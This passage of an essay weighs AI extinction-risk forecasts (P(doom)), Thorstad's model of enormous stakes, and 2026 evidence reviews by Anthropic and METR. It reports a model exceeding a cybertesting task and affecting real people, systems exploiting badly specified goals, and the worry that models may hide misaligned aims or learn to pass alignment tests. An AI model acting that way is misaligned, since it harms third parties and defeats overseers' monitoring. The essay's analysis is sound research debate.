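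A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out how often a huge one should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nothing comparable exists for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will advance and how people will govern it.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, which they argue can't reveal who is good at judging rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. If both answered the same questions,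 much of the noise would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but no forecaster will ever answer that many either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification beyond somebody's guess. They would accept forecasts of more ordinary matters, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

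These points weigh heavily against treating P(doom) as a measurement, but less heavily against Carlsmith, who calls his numbers subjective and unstable and says he gives them mainly to make disagreement more productive. The comparison with the superforecasters did make it more productive, by showing that the dispute was over the fourth and fifth premises.

Several readers replied that uncertainty doesn't favour either side. One of them, Aryeh Englander, notes that the essay also predicts that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. This forecast has no more past cases or theory behind it than the ones the essay rejects. He agrees with the essay that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

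Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that people can be held to account for the probabilities they state, whereas a politician who speaks of "serious concern" can never be shown wrong. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in this. Her argument is sound for predictions about AI progress over a few years, but it doesn't help much with predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

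A decision may not need a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety programme would cost $1 trillion and reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and the programme is worth its price if the risk is above 0.125 percent. On these grounds, people who put the risk at 1 percent and at 20 percent should both support it, and so should the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put it at 0.38 percent.

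Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of reasoning as the danger, because with so many lives at stake, even a 1 percent guess justifies almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. The decision then rests entirely on a number with no method behind it. The example also includes a guess that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If the programme had no effect or made matters worse, no estimate of the risk would justify it.

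Another reader of the essay asks what P(doom) assumes about people's efforts to prevent the disaster. The risk from an asteroid looks small if astronomers are sure to deflect it, but their work is still needed. With AI, it is hard even to describe a world without such efforts, because companies work on making their products controllable anyway. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also express uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability.

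### Thorstad's doubts about enormous stakes

The calculation about the safety programme counted only people alive now. Many people who fear superintelligent AI also count everyone who might live later, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny reduction in risk seems to outweigh everything else. Thorstad disputes this step in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

He considers a simple model in which every century has the same risk *r* of ending humanity, and every century that people survive has the same value *v*. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting the centuries that can be expected to follow. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

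*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Surprisingly, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. A tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but if every century is that dangerous, people who survive this one will probably not last long anyway, so there is less future to save.

The usual answer is that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be much safer. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration expected nearly all the danger to come before 2100. Thorstad replies that people who rely on such a large fall in risk have to give reasons to expect it, and he finds the existing reasons weak.

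His argument weakens the claim that AI safety should come before every other cause because trillions of people might one day live. It barely affects the case for protecting the eight billion people alive today, and that case is enough to support a modest version of premise 5.

### Reviews of the evidence

Several researchers have asked how much evidence there is for each premise. Rose Hadshar, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), examined claims that closely match Carlsmith's premises. She found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, as the boat-racing program did. On power-seeking, she found strong theoretical arguments but no public example of a misaligned system doing it. She thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

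The experiments on blackmail and shutdown came later, and by 2026 there were incidents outside purely simulated settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The incident is good evidence that a capable model can overstep its instructions with real consequences, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to gain lasting power over people.

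In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. They also said governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may choose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to help. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mostly about acting too early, while people who fear superintelligent AI worry mostly about waiting too long.

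Companies now publish assessments of their own models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Like Carlsmith, Anthropic divides the case into steps, but it uses words instead of percentages and gives evidence for each of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

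Anthropic also claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, general misalignment nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. By its own account, each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combined, they could justify the stronger claim, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. A model that was good at hiding its aims might defeat several of them at once.

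In October, METR reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

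Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An outside review on these terms is better than none, but a company that can veto the review's publication still has a lot of control over what the public learns.

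The problem extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Skeptics can take some comfort from METR's conclusion, because experts who had seen confidential evidence thought the risk from the July 2026 models was low. But if a risk is low because AI systems can't yet do enough harm, it will rise as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models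 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
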